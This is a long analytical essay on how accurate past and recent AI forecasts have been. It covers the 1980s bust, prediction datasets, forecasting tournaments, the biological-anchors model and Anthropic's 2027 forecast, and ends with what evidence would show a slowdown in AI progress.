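The boom ended within the decade. In *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, published in Communications of the ACM, Haigh explains that companies bought software to replace scarce experts, then found they needed new experts to maintain it. By 1989, Digital had 59 technical staff looking after its expert systems, which few other companies could afford. The American military gave up on its self-driving vehicle at the end of 1987 and moved its computing research towards numerical processing. Japan's ten-year plan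 ended in the early 1990s without producing the promised intelligent computers. According to Haigh, the real AI winter followed and lasted two decades.

At least one person described this outcome in advance. In 1984, while funding was still plentiful, the Yale researcher Drew McDermott asked a conference to imagine the next five years going badly. The military vehicles would fail to drive, the Fifth Generation project and the start-ups would fail, and nobody could get money for anything connected with AI. He called this an unlikely worst case, but much of it happened roughly on his schedule. Since he gave no probability, nobody can score it as a forecast.

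The bust's effect on forecasts of human-level AI is much harder to determine. Muehlhauser concludes that the excitement of the 1980s was mainly about useful, narrow products, so their failure gave people little reason to revise a date for general intelligence. Hardly anyone had published such a date. The main collection of forecasts contains only three made by individuals between 1971 and 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. All three estimated when computers would match the brain's computing power, a method that depended little on the success of expert systems. Muehlhauser knew of no survey of experts between Michie's and one in 2005.

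### The study of 95 predictions

Many people believe that forecasters always predict human-level AI is about 20 years away. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) is the usual evidence. It used a database that two researchers at the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compiled by searching the literature. The database contains 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 implied a date for human-level AI.

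Stuart Armstrong reduced each of the 95 forecasts to a single year. For a range, he used the midpoint; for a forecast with probabilities, the year given a 50% chance; and for a group, the median answer. If someone had given a date only for partial or superhuman AI, he used that date unadjusted. These rules made very different statements comparable, but they also gave a survey of dozens of people no more weight than a remark by a journalist.

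Armstrong and Sotala labelled 62 predictions as expert and 33 as non-expert. Of these, 21 expert and 13 non-expert predictions placed AI 16 to 25 years ahead. The two groups were similar overall, and both resembled the 15 predictions that had already failed. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise made no detectable difference to the predictions.

The comparison between experts and non-experts probably rested on a misread spreadsheet. Katja Grace reported in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016) that the published data had no column for whether a forecaster was an expert. Another column recorded how the forecaster had reached the date, and 62 predictions were marked "expert authority" there. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that misreading this column probably caused the error.

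The entry seems to have covered experts who gave no reasons and non-experts who relied on experts. Good, Moravec and three others therefore appeared in both groups. Darrach, the *Life* journalist, counted as an expert.

Armstrong then sorted an edited version of the data by the forecasters' actual fields, separating AGI researchers from other AI researchers.

| Forecasters | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
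|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups differ greatly, although some contain only a few people. The corrected figures don't show that experts are accurate, since a difference between groups doesn't show which is right. AGI researchers may know more than other AI researchers, or people who expect AGI soon may be more likely to work on it.

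Armstrong and Sotala also distrusted expert dates because of research on expertise, independently of the spreadsheet. Studies find that people develop good judgement on repeated tasks with quick feedback, but someone predicting when human-level AI will arrive gets no feedback for decades. This is a reason to distrust anyone's confident date, including a sceptic's. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, added case studies of five well-known predictions and again found experts overconfident.

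### Public statements and the lifetime hypothesis

AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* is a cleaned version of the same database, with 65 predictions. AI Impacts removed duplicates, survey summaries and entries that seemed to have been collected in a biased way, and added some missing predictions.

All six predictions from before 1980 implied a shorter wait for AI than the median for the whole set, which was 30 years. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, the probability that all six would is (1/2)⁶, or about 1.6%. After that, the waits hardly changed. Predictions from before and after 2000 had similar spreads, and the correlation between the year of a prediction and the wait it implied was only 0.13. But most of the predictions were made within 20 years of each other, so this is weak evidence about how opinion changes over the long run.

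People who make public statements also tend to give earlier dates than similar people who answer surveys. AI Impacts estimates the difference at roughly a decade, though it varied widely. One survey's median was 23 years later than the matching public statements, another's was two years earlier, and about half of the surveys showed no clear gap. One would expect some gap if people with surprising views are more eager to publish them.

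AI Impacts found practically no correlation (−0.017) between forecasters' ages and how many years away they expected AI to be. This is evidence against another common suspicion, that forecasters place AI just before their own deaths, perhaps hoping that it will save them. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, named this idea the Maes-Garreau law in 2007, after the researcher Pattie Maes and the writer Joel Garreau. If it were true, a 30-year-old would tend to put AI about 50 years away and a 70-year-old about ten, so the correlation would be strongly negative.

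Armstrong and Sotala tested the idea more directly by comparing 55 predictions with each forecaster's life expectancy. Only 12 fell within five years of the expected date of death. These data don't support the idea, though forecasters may have other motives for the dates they choose.

### Do forecasts always recede?

Sceptics often argue that since AI has always been 20 years away, today's predicted dates will be pushed back too. The best evidence for this is that forecasters kept predicting similar waits as the years passed. If people choose a wait short enough to sound exciting but long enough to avoid embarrassment, their predicted dates will move about a year later every year, regardless of research progress.

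But the sample is badly skewed towards people with bold opinions. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the 65 predictions came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and people Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. AI Impacts left surveys out of the cleaned set, so it is missing the computer scientists Michie surveyed, who were more numerous and more cautious than the other early forecasters.

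The 15 failed predictions are also closer to one shared mistake than to 15 separate ones. Most date from before the AI winter, and many of the early forecasters knew one another and shared assumptions, such as the belief that chess held the key to intelligence. And until a technology arrives, every forecast of its arrival that has come due will have failed, whether the technology is a year away or will never arrive.

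Surveys provide a rough check on whether forecast dates always recede. The median in Michie's 1972 poll was 2022, and the 50% date in the first AI Impacts survey, in 2016, was 2061. The date had slipped by 39 years in 44 years, almost as fast as the sceptics' rule predicts, though the definitions and methods differed, so the exact figure means little. But by the latest survey the date had moved 19 years earlier, and the Metaculus forecast has shortened even more sharply, which doesn't fit a rule that forecasts always recede.

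The reversal doesn't show that the new dates are right, since Simon and Minsky also expected AI soon. Today's forecasters have far more measurements than Simon and Minsky did, but a trend gives a date only if continuing it is enough to reach the milestone. McCarthy came to think it wasn't enough, and many of the researchers in the Cybernews survey also expect to need a breakthrough. Nobody has a good method for predicting when one will come.

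## How accurate have recent AI forecasts been?

Most AI forecasts made since 2022 that have come due were either about right or underestimated progress. They covered test scores, revenue and other outcomes no more than about three years ahead. Nobody can yet score forecasts of when AGI will arrive, although one well-known forecast, from Anthropic, comes due within months.

### The 2022 tournament

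From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Participants forecast threats such as nuclear war, pandemics and AI, along with many nearer-term events. They first answered alone. Superforecasters and experts then discussed the questions in separate teams, moved into mixed teams, and finally read what other teams had written. They could revise their answers at every stage, and could win prize money for accuracy and for persuasive reasoning. The last revisions came on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

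Accounts differ on how many superforecasters and experts took part. Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, which matches the institute's total of 169. Ezra Karger, who helped run the tournament, put the numbers at about 100 superforecasters and 80 to 100 experts in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. He was probably rounding, so Hadshar's figures are safer to use.

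At least 23 of the 89 experts specialised in AI, but only five to nine of them answered the tournament's main questions about when advanced AI would arrive. The experts were also an unusual group. Readers commenting on Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* quoted figures from the full results showing that 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which takes a strong interest in existential risks, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

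By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores the forecasts on those questions. Its summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to four AI results.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | AI experts |
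|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These seem to be the probabilities the groups gave to progress at least as fast as what happened. If so, a well-calibrated group would average about 50% over many such questions, because progress would be faster than it expected about half the time. Both groups underestimated progress, and the superforecasters were further off.

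Four questions are a small sample, and these four were closely connected. Better language models raised all of the scores, so anyone who underestimated language models would have been wrong on every question. The superforecasters also underestimated training costs. Their median forecast for the most expensive AI training run by 2024 was $35 million, but by mid-2023 a leak had put the cost of training GPT-4 at $63 million, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, a blog post about the results.

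The same post quotes Peter McCluskey, one of the superforecasters, as saying that many of his colleagues suspected recent AI progress was the same sort of hype that had led to earlier disappointments. They were relying on the history of AI winters, which turned out to be a poor guide this time.

Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The experts did better on AI but worse on climate technology, where both groups overestimated progress. For example, the median expert predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster predicted $4.50, but it cost $7.50. In both fields, the experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did. Experts may expect more progress in whatever technology they work on, in which case their better AI forecasts were partly luck.

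Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. The median of the participants' forecasts was much more accurate than the individual forecasts. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

The Forecasting Research Institute calculated these results over all 38 questions. Many of these were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and the simple rules do well on such questions. The results therefore aren't enough to conclude that people should forecast AI by drawing a line through the data. We also can't tell from them whether a trend line would have predicted the Olympiad gold medal.

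Effort or skill did improve scores in the tournament. The typical member of a comparison group drawn from the educated public would have ranked around the 3rd percentile of participants.

### AI Digest's survey for 2025

AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked people to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI analysed the 421 responses. Most respondents came through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. Half of the respondents expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, while the researchers who answered the AI Impacts survey in December 2024 gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2042. The AI Digest forecasts were therefore a good test of whether people with short timelines expect too much progress.

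| Question | Value when the survey ran | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine-learning problems (1 = human expert) | 0.60, then 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real software faults | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
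| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

(Where the table shows two starting values, the second includes OpenAI's o3 model. AI Digest updated its reference figures several weeks after the survey opened, so some people answered with the older ones in front of them.)

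The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exact. The RE-Bench outcome is a little uncertain because it comes from one model, Gemini 3 Pro, on five of the seven problems, and a rival model might have scored higher. Respondents' forecasts were 20 points too low on Cybench and nearly 13 points too low on OSWorld. Epoch AI first recorded the OSWorld result as 66.3% and called the forecast fairly close, then corrected the result to 72.6%.

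SWE-bench Verified was the only test on which respondents forecast too high a score, and flaws in the test may be part of the reason. Epoch AI doubted this because it estimated that only 5 to 10% of the problems were faulty. But in February 2026, OpenAI reported an audit of 138 of the test's 500 problems, all of which models often failed. It found that at least 59.4% of the audited problems, or about 16% of the whole test, had checks that reject correct solutions. A model that solved every other problem would score about 84%, so a model probably could not have reached the forecast 88% without cheating.

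The largest error was on revenue. Respondents expected far too little growth, even though they were more excited about AI than almost anyone. Part of the error came from the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used an OpenAI number from August 2024. The true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents who explained their reasoning expected revenue to double or triple. Tripling the correct figure gives $19.2 billion, but revenue grew 4.8-fold.

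Respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecasts were a 60% chance of a rise for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. The forecasts have a Brier score of about 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time, and most of the error came from the weapons question. Many respondents argued, probably correctly, that models would struggle to invent truly new threats. But meaningful help to people with only basic training was enough for OpenAI to raise the rating, and these respondents wrongly expected that models wouldn't provide it.

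The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has said that AI becomes more impressive at the rate people with short timelines expect, but more useful only at the rate people with long timelines expect. The benchmark results fit his claim about impressiveness, but the revenue doesn't fit his claim about usefulness, unless customers were paying for benefits they had yet to receive. AI Digest has since opened a survey for 2026.

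### LEAP's first results

Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, panelists in LEAP's fourth wave forecast the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030.

After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, reaching the level experts had forecast for 2030 before their 2026 forecast came due. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* explains that the question won't resolve below 33%, even if later sets of problems prove harder.

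The experts expected too little, but the test was too small to measure well by how much. One reader pointed out that the section had only 15 problems, which makes each worth almost seven percentage points. The median forecast of 14% amounts to about two problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five, so the large percentage error was a miss of about three problems. Each of the best earlier models had solved one, but the same reader noted that they had solved three different problems between them, which makes the improvement look smaller.

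LEAP's forecasts for METR's 80% time horizon are for the end of 2026, so a final score isn't possible yet. But by early May, with more than seven months left, METR had already published a value above the public's median forecast and less than half an hour below the medians of the experts and superforecasters. Unless METR revises its measurements downwards or progress nearly stops, all three groups will have underestimated the time horizon.

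### Biological anchors

When a long-range forecast depends on stated assumptions about measurable quantities, people can check those assumptions long before the forecast date. Cotra's 2020 biological-anchors study, which had a median of 2052, is the best example.

Cotra used comparisons with biology to make several estimates of how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI system, and weighted each one. She then projected how fast the computation available for training would grow, based on how much companies would spend and how fast the price of computation would fall. Better algorithms also let developers get the same result from less computation. Multiplying computation by this gain gives "effective compute", and the forecast date is when effective compute reaches the required amount.

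Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares these assumptions with what has happened since. It uses a 2025 report card by John Crox, who drew on Epoch AI's measurements to grade Tom Davidson's later version of the model.

| Growth per year | Assumed by Cotra and Davidson | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Computation for the largest training runs | about 2.8 times | 3.6 times |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
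| Effective compute | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

(The 2.8 is simply 3.6 divided by 1.3.)

Cotra's assumptions about spending and prices were close, even though few people in 2020 expected companies to build data centres on today's scale. She did not allow for longer training runs, which explains some of the gap in the first row.

The assumption about algorithms failed, which explains about three-quarters of the shortfall in effective compute on a logarithmic scale. Cotra relied mainly on a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown, who measured how much computation it took to match AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012. By 2019 it took 44 times less. The requirement had halved about every 16 months, so efficiency grew by about 68% a year.

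Cotra then lowered this rate to about 30%. She reasoned that researchers could work directly on a simple, well-defined test such as image recognition, but nobody could yet measure progress towards training a transformative system. The argument was sensible, but it moved her estimate in the wrong direction. Later research found that the measured rate can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks. Matching AlexNet had become easy, so researchers had already made most of the simple improvements, while many remained to be made in the most advanced systems.

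Cotra had warned readers that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends". The blogger nostalgebraist objected at the time that she had spent her effort on the wrong parts of the model. Marius Hobbhahn, now of Apollo Research, later criticized the model for using single values for quantities such as algorithmic progress, when a range would have shown how uncertain the date was.

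By a rough calculation, the error changes the timeline by about a decade. Astral Codex Ten estimates that effective compute had to grow by about twelve orders of magnitude, or a factor of a trillion. That takes about 22 years if it grows 3.6 times a year, but less than 12 if it grows 10.7 times a year. When Crox put the measured growth into Davidson's model, the model's date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030. Hadshar had earlier replaced some of Cotra's inputs with the median forecasts of the tournament's superforecasters, which gave a date of about 2080.

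Astral Codex Ten concludes that Cotra's date was about twenty years too late. Since AGI has not arrived, this conclusion relies on current opinion about when it will, and experts disagree. LEAP's experts still gave a median of 2050 this spring, though for a demanding definition of AGI. The measurements show that Cotra's model should have produced an earlier date, but they don't confirm its estimate of how much computation AGI needs. If AGI needs more than the model assumed, it could still arrive later.

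### Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI

In March 2025, Anthropic told the White House in its recommendations for a national AI plan that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". It said such systems would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. In an essay cited in the recommendations, Amodei adds that they could work alone on tasks lasting days or weeks, and that the computers used to train one could run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed.

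Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined Anthropic's forecast in late 2025 in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* He knew of no other AI company with an official timeline. Anthropic had not said how likely it thought the forecast was. Its phrase "we expect" suggests a probability above 50%, but Amodei and the company had elsewhere used weaker words such as "could". Greenblatt assumed they meant about 50%, while his own estimate was 6%.

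People could argue for years about whether an AI is as good as a Nobel Prize winner, so he also proposed a test. On his reading, powerful AI could do virtually all AI research without human help, nearly all the remote scientific work at most companies in most relevant fields, and the vast majority of office jobs that people can do remotely. If AI clearly can't do any of these by the start of July 2027, he would count the forecast as false.

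Greenblatt based his main argument on METR's time horizons. The trend at the time pointed to horizons of about 16 hours at a 50% success rate, and 3 hours at 80%, by the end of 2026. He reasoned that AI would have to be doing all of an AI company's research engineering by that point to be on course for powerful AI in March 2027. He thought that only a breakthrough could close this gap in time, and that breakthroughs of that size came about once a decade. He considered the objection that AI would break the trend by speeding up AI research, but he expected a large speed-up only after AI had become much more capable.

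By May 2026, METR had estimated the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to be "at least 16 hours" and had published an 80% horizon just above 3 hours. Both values arrived more than seven months earlier than Greenblatt had extrapolated.

Even so, AI is well short of what Anthropic's forecast requires. Because the company had published few intermediate predictions, Greenblatt worked out his own by compressing the schedule in *AI 2027*. He predicted that by September 2026, AI would make research engineers about five times as productive and complete most engineering tasks that take a person many months. By February 2027, it would do all AI research. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The rise was very fast, but Anthropic used its own models to make the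 ratings, and people were still leading most of the work.

In one of his shorter-term forecasts, Amodei expected AI to be writing 90% of code by some point between June and September 2025, and perhaps essentially all of it by about March 2026. Greenblatt judged that the 90% forecast had not come true. Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, so even at Amodei's own company the forecast seems to have been early, though not absurdly so. Greenblatt also argued that the share of code written by AI matters less than it seems to. In late 2025, AI was probably writing most of Anthropic's committed code, yet staff said it made them only 20 to 40% faster.

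Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by early 2027 has several months left, but it now looks likely to fail. Failure would be only modest evidence against Anthropic's judgement, because a calibrated forecaster's 50% predictions fail half the time. It would be stronger evidence against someone who had been nearly certain.

### From short forecasts to distant dates

So far, we can't tell whose AGI dates to adopt by looking at who forecasts the next few years best. In AI Digest's survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than people who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Those with longer timelines did slightly better, by a margin small enough to be chance.

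Part of the reason is that people can agree about test scores but disagree about what they mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland, whose median for AGI was then about 2031, and Erdil, who has argued that it is decades away. They disagree mainly about how much progress towards HLMI a high benchmark score indicates, and another year of accurate benchmark forecasts by either of them wouldn't settle that.

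The tournament gave a similar result for long-term risks. The Forecasting Research Institute found practically no correlation between how accurate people were on the 38 questions and how likely they thought various catastrophes were by 2100. These forecasts were about risks rather than arrival dates, but the difficulty is the same. The institute had also scored participants on how well they predicted one another's answers, hoping that this might be an early sign of good long-range judgement. The people who scored best gave lower probabilities of catastrophe. Accuracy on the 38 questions showed no such pattern, so using this score as a substitute for accuracy would have favoured the optimists without good reason.

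*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of argument during the tournament barely moved either side. The institute then brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI risk and asked them how their views would change if various events happened by 2030. One group put the risk of an AI catastrophe this century at about 25%, and the other put it at 0.1%. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that learning the answer to the most informative question would be expected to narrow this gap by only about one percentage point. Yet both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100.

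Distant forecasts are also less stable than near ones. The tournament's superforecasters gave a 21% chance that by 2050 the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say AGI exists. In a survey shortly afterwards, they gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070. The two numbers don't strictly contradict each other, because more people answered the second question, which described AGI as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour, or a change just as profound. But a forecaster with a settled view of AGI would be unlikely to give a lower chance for a date 20 years later.

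The recent errors in AI forecasts were mostly underestimates of progress. It is reasonable to move an AGI date earlier if it was calculated from a growth rate now known to be too low, as Cotra's was. It is much less clear that forecasters should move their dates if they already expected benchmark scores to rise quickly and think the remaining problems lie elsewhere.

The tournament's next large set of questions resolves in 2030, including whether Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and AI experts gave it 9%. If he has, their Brier scores will be 0.98 and 0.83, both very poor, though the experts' will be better. If he hasn't, the scores will be 0.0001 and 0.0081, both almost perfect. That second outcome would be very weak evidence about whose median date for a related milestone is closer, the superforecasters' 2060 or the experts' 2046.

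## What counts as evidence that AI progress has slowed?

By early December 2026, none of the main measures of AI progress clearly showed a slowdown. Epoch AI's index of AI ability had risen at a fairly steady rate since 2024, and an outside review found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. But every measure has faults that could hide a slowdown or falsely suggest one.

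### Test scores and task lengths

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many tests, so it can keep rising after AI has mastered the older ones. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has grown by 14 points a year since late 2024, close to its earlier estimate of 15. OpenAI calculates its own version of the index and gets 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to a Russian press report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

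A slowdown would mean fewer points per year. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam offers the rule of thumb that each doubling of the 80% time horizon has accompanied a gain of about five points. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double roughly every four months. If growth fell to seven points a year, each doubling would take eight or nine months.

The index relies on tests that a computer can grade, so it leaves out much of what people do at work. It also covers only models that Epoch AI can test, so it can lag well behind what companies have built.

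The nonprofit METR calculates AI time horizons by timing skilled people on a set of tasks, having AI attempt the same tasks and fitting a curve to the results. A slowdown would appear as an increase in the time it takes for the horizon to double.

The method needs tasks that are hard enough for the best models to fail, and METR is running out of them. In January 2026, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called even the larger set "nearly saturated". When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May, it warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that values above 16 hours are unreliable. By mid-August, METR had not added another model.

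If METR kept testing new models on the same tasks, its chart would eventually flatten even if the models kept improving. For now, we can't tell from the time horizon whether progress has slowed since the spring.

### Progress inside AI companies

Companies use their newest models for months before outsiders can test them. METR got a rare look at such models when it spent 11 weeks, from August to October 2026, examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. Zvi's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the findings. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR judged that progress had about doubled in speed, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true speedup were 1.3x or 3x.

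METR thinks most of the acceleration came from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. It is confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that increases in spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. Spending on experiments or staff could have risen without training runs growing any faster, so both findings may be partly right.

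The evidence of acceleration is also weaker than the headline suggests. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR warned that the index favours tasks that are easy to check and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals. Zvi believes the acceleration is real, but accepts that the public models alone could be read as a single jump at Mythos with no other change in the rate of progress.

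Outsiders can't check much of this evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid speeding up other developers.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents complete its researchers' real tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

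If these rates stopped rising, that would be good evidence of a slowdown, provided that researchers kept delegating the same kinds of work. But OpenAI warns that the kinds of work may have changed. In October, agents completed 79% of jobs that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of jobs that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. If researchers delegated equal numbers of each, the average would be 52%. If they switched to three monitoring jobs for every coding job, the average would rise to 65.5% even if the agents had not improved.

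Time horizons are also much shorter on real tasks than on tests. Naam estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take people about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure for unclear or impossible assignments. Those lengths are 41 and 33 times shorter than he would expect from the companies' index scores. Part of the difference arises because METR times people who are new to a project, and someone who knows it well might be up to ten times faster.

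A low level of performance doesn't mean that progress has slowed, however. Naam's numbers show that forecasters who treated test results as a guide to real work expected too much, and they would show this even if AI were improving faster than ever.

### Productivity and adoption

METR has also run randomised trials of whether AI makes programmers faster. In the first, in early 2025, 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks from open-source projects that they knew well. METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut their time by 20%. They actually took 19% longer when they could use AI.

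Many people took the result as a sign that AI was less useful than its test scores implied, which was fair for those developers and tools. It couldn't show that AI had stopped improving, because METR had no earlier trial to compare it with. The developers also knew their projects unusually well, so AI helped them less than it would help a newcomer.

METR began a second trial later that year and reported on it in February 2026. Developers from the first trial now finished about 18% faster with AI, and new recruits about 4% faster, but both estimates were uncertain enough to be consistent with no effect. METR thought the estimates were probably too low, because some developers refused to take part or held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. This problem gets worse as AI improves, because the people who benefit most are the least willing to risk working without it. Later trials of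 this kind could therefore miss much of the benefit.

Surveys avoid that problem but depend on people's impressions, which proved inaccurate in the first trial. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence.

A slowdown in adoption would mean that the number of users, or the amount they spend, grows more slowly. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at a rate of eightfold a year in early 2026. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. As Anthropic becomes a larger part of the total, the combined growth rate rises even if neither company's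 growth speeds up.

Adoption across the economy is more gradual. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August 2026 that the share of firms using AI, measured by the same US Census question, had risen from 18% to 22% in eight months. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, writes that Stanford's AI100 study, a long-running review of the field, concluded in November that AI "is not yet paying its way".

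Neither figure is much use for timing a slowdown in the technology. Firms could spend years adopting abilities that AI already has, so adoption might keep rising long after progress had stopped. Adoption could also stall because of prices, regulation or distrust while the models kept improving.

### Why a slowdown is hard to see early

Suppose a model has a 50% time horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes, which was METR's January 2026 estimate for Claude Opus 4.5. The table compares what happens if the horizon then doubles every four months with what happens if progress slows and it doubles every eight months.

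| Months later | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 8 months | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 15 hours | 9 hours | 1.7 |
| 12 | 43 hours | 15 hours | 2.8 |
| 18 | 121 hours | 25 hours | 4.8 |

After *t* months, the ratio between the two paths is 2^(*t*/8). METR's interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes, so the upper bound was 4.3 times the lower. The two paths take about 17 months to differ by that much. By then even the slower path is beyond 16 hours, where METR's current tasks no longer give reliable values.

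This comparison is a little too pessimistic. METR gives every model the same tasks, so an unusually easy or hard set affects them all similarly, and some of the error cancels when comparing models. Several models released over the period would also establish the trend better than one at each end. Still, a slowdown that halved the growth rate could easily continue for most of a year before anyone could be sure of it.

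Naam's claim that real work is falling further behind the forecasts has the same weakness. He compares OpenAI's results for June with those for October. Over four months, growth at the two doubling times in the table would differ by a factor of only 1.4. A change in what researchers delegated could produce a difference of that size.

Results for a single model can seem to show both that progress has slowed and that it hasn't. When METR first measured Opus 4.5, on its older set of tasks, the 50% horizon was a record 4 hours 49 minutes. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* noted that the 80% horizon was 27 minutes, about the same as for older models. Anyone who followed only the 80% figure could have concluded in December 2025 that progress had stalled. Less than five months later, METR published an 80% horizon of just over three hours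 for Mythos Preview, measured on the newer tasks.

Fitting a curve that levels off is useful for estimating where progress will flatten only once the levelling off has begun. METR explains that the early part of such a curve looks just like exponential growth, so tiny differences in the data lead to very different estimates of the final level.

### The plateau debate of 2024 and 2025

In November 2024, several news organisations reported that AI companies were gaining less than they had hoped from larger pre-training runs, in which a model learns by predicting huge amounts of text. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pre-training had plateaued. The release of GPT-4.5 in February 2025 seemed to confirm this. It was OpenAI's largest model at the time, but smaller and cheaper models beat it on many tests of mathematics and programming.

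Those smaller models were "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before answering. Companies train them partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for reaching correct answers. Because of the first ones, OpenAI's o1 and o3, many people came to believe in early 2025 that AGI was close. In the second half of the year, according to the podcaster Wiblin (2026), people pushed their forecasts later than they had been before reasoning models appeared.

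GPT-5 came out in August, a month after METR's first developer trial. Many users had expected a leap as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and were disappointed. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the field, called the model overhyped. But OpenAI had released several models since GPT-4, including o3 only four months earlier, so people were comparing GPT-5 with models much closer to it in ability. Frequent releases make each improvement look small, even if overall progress has not slowed.

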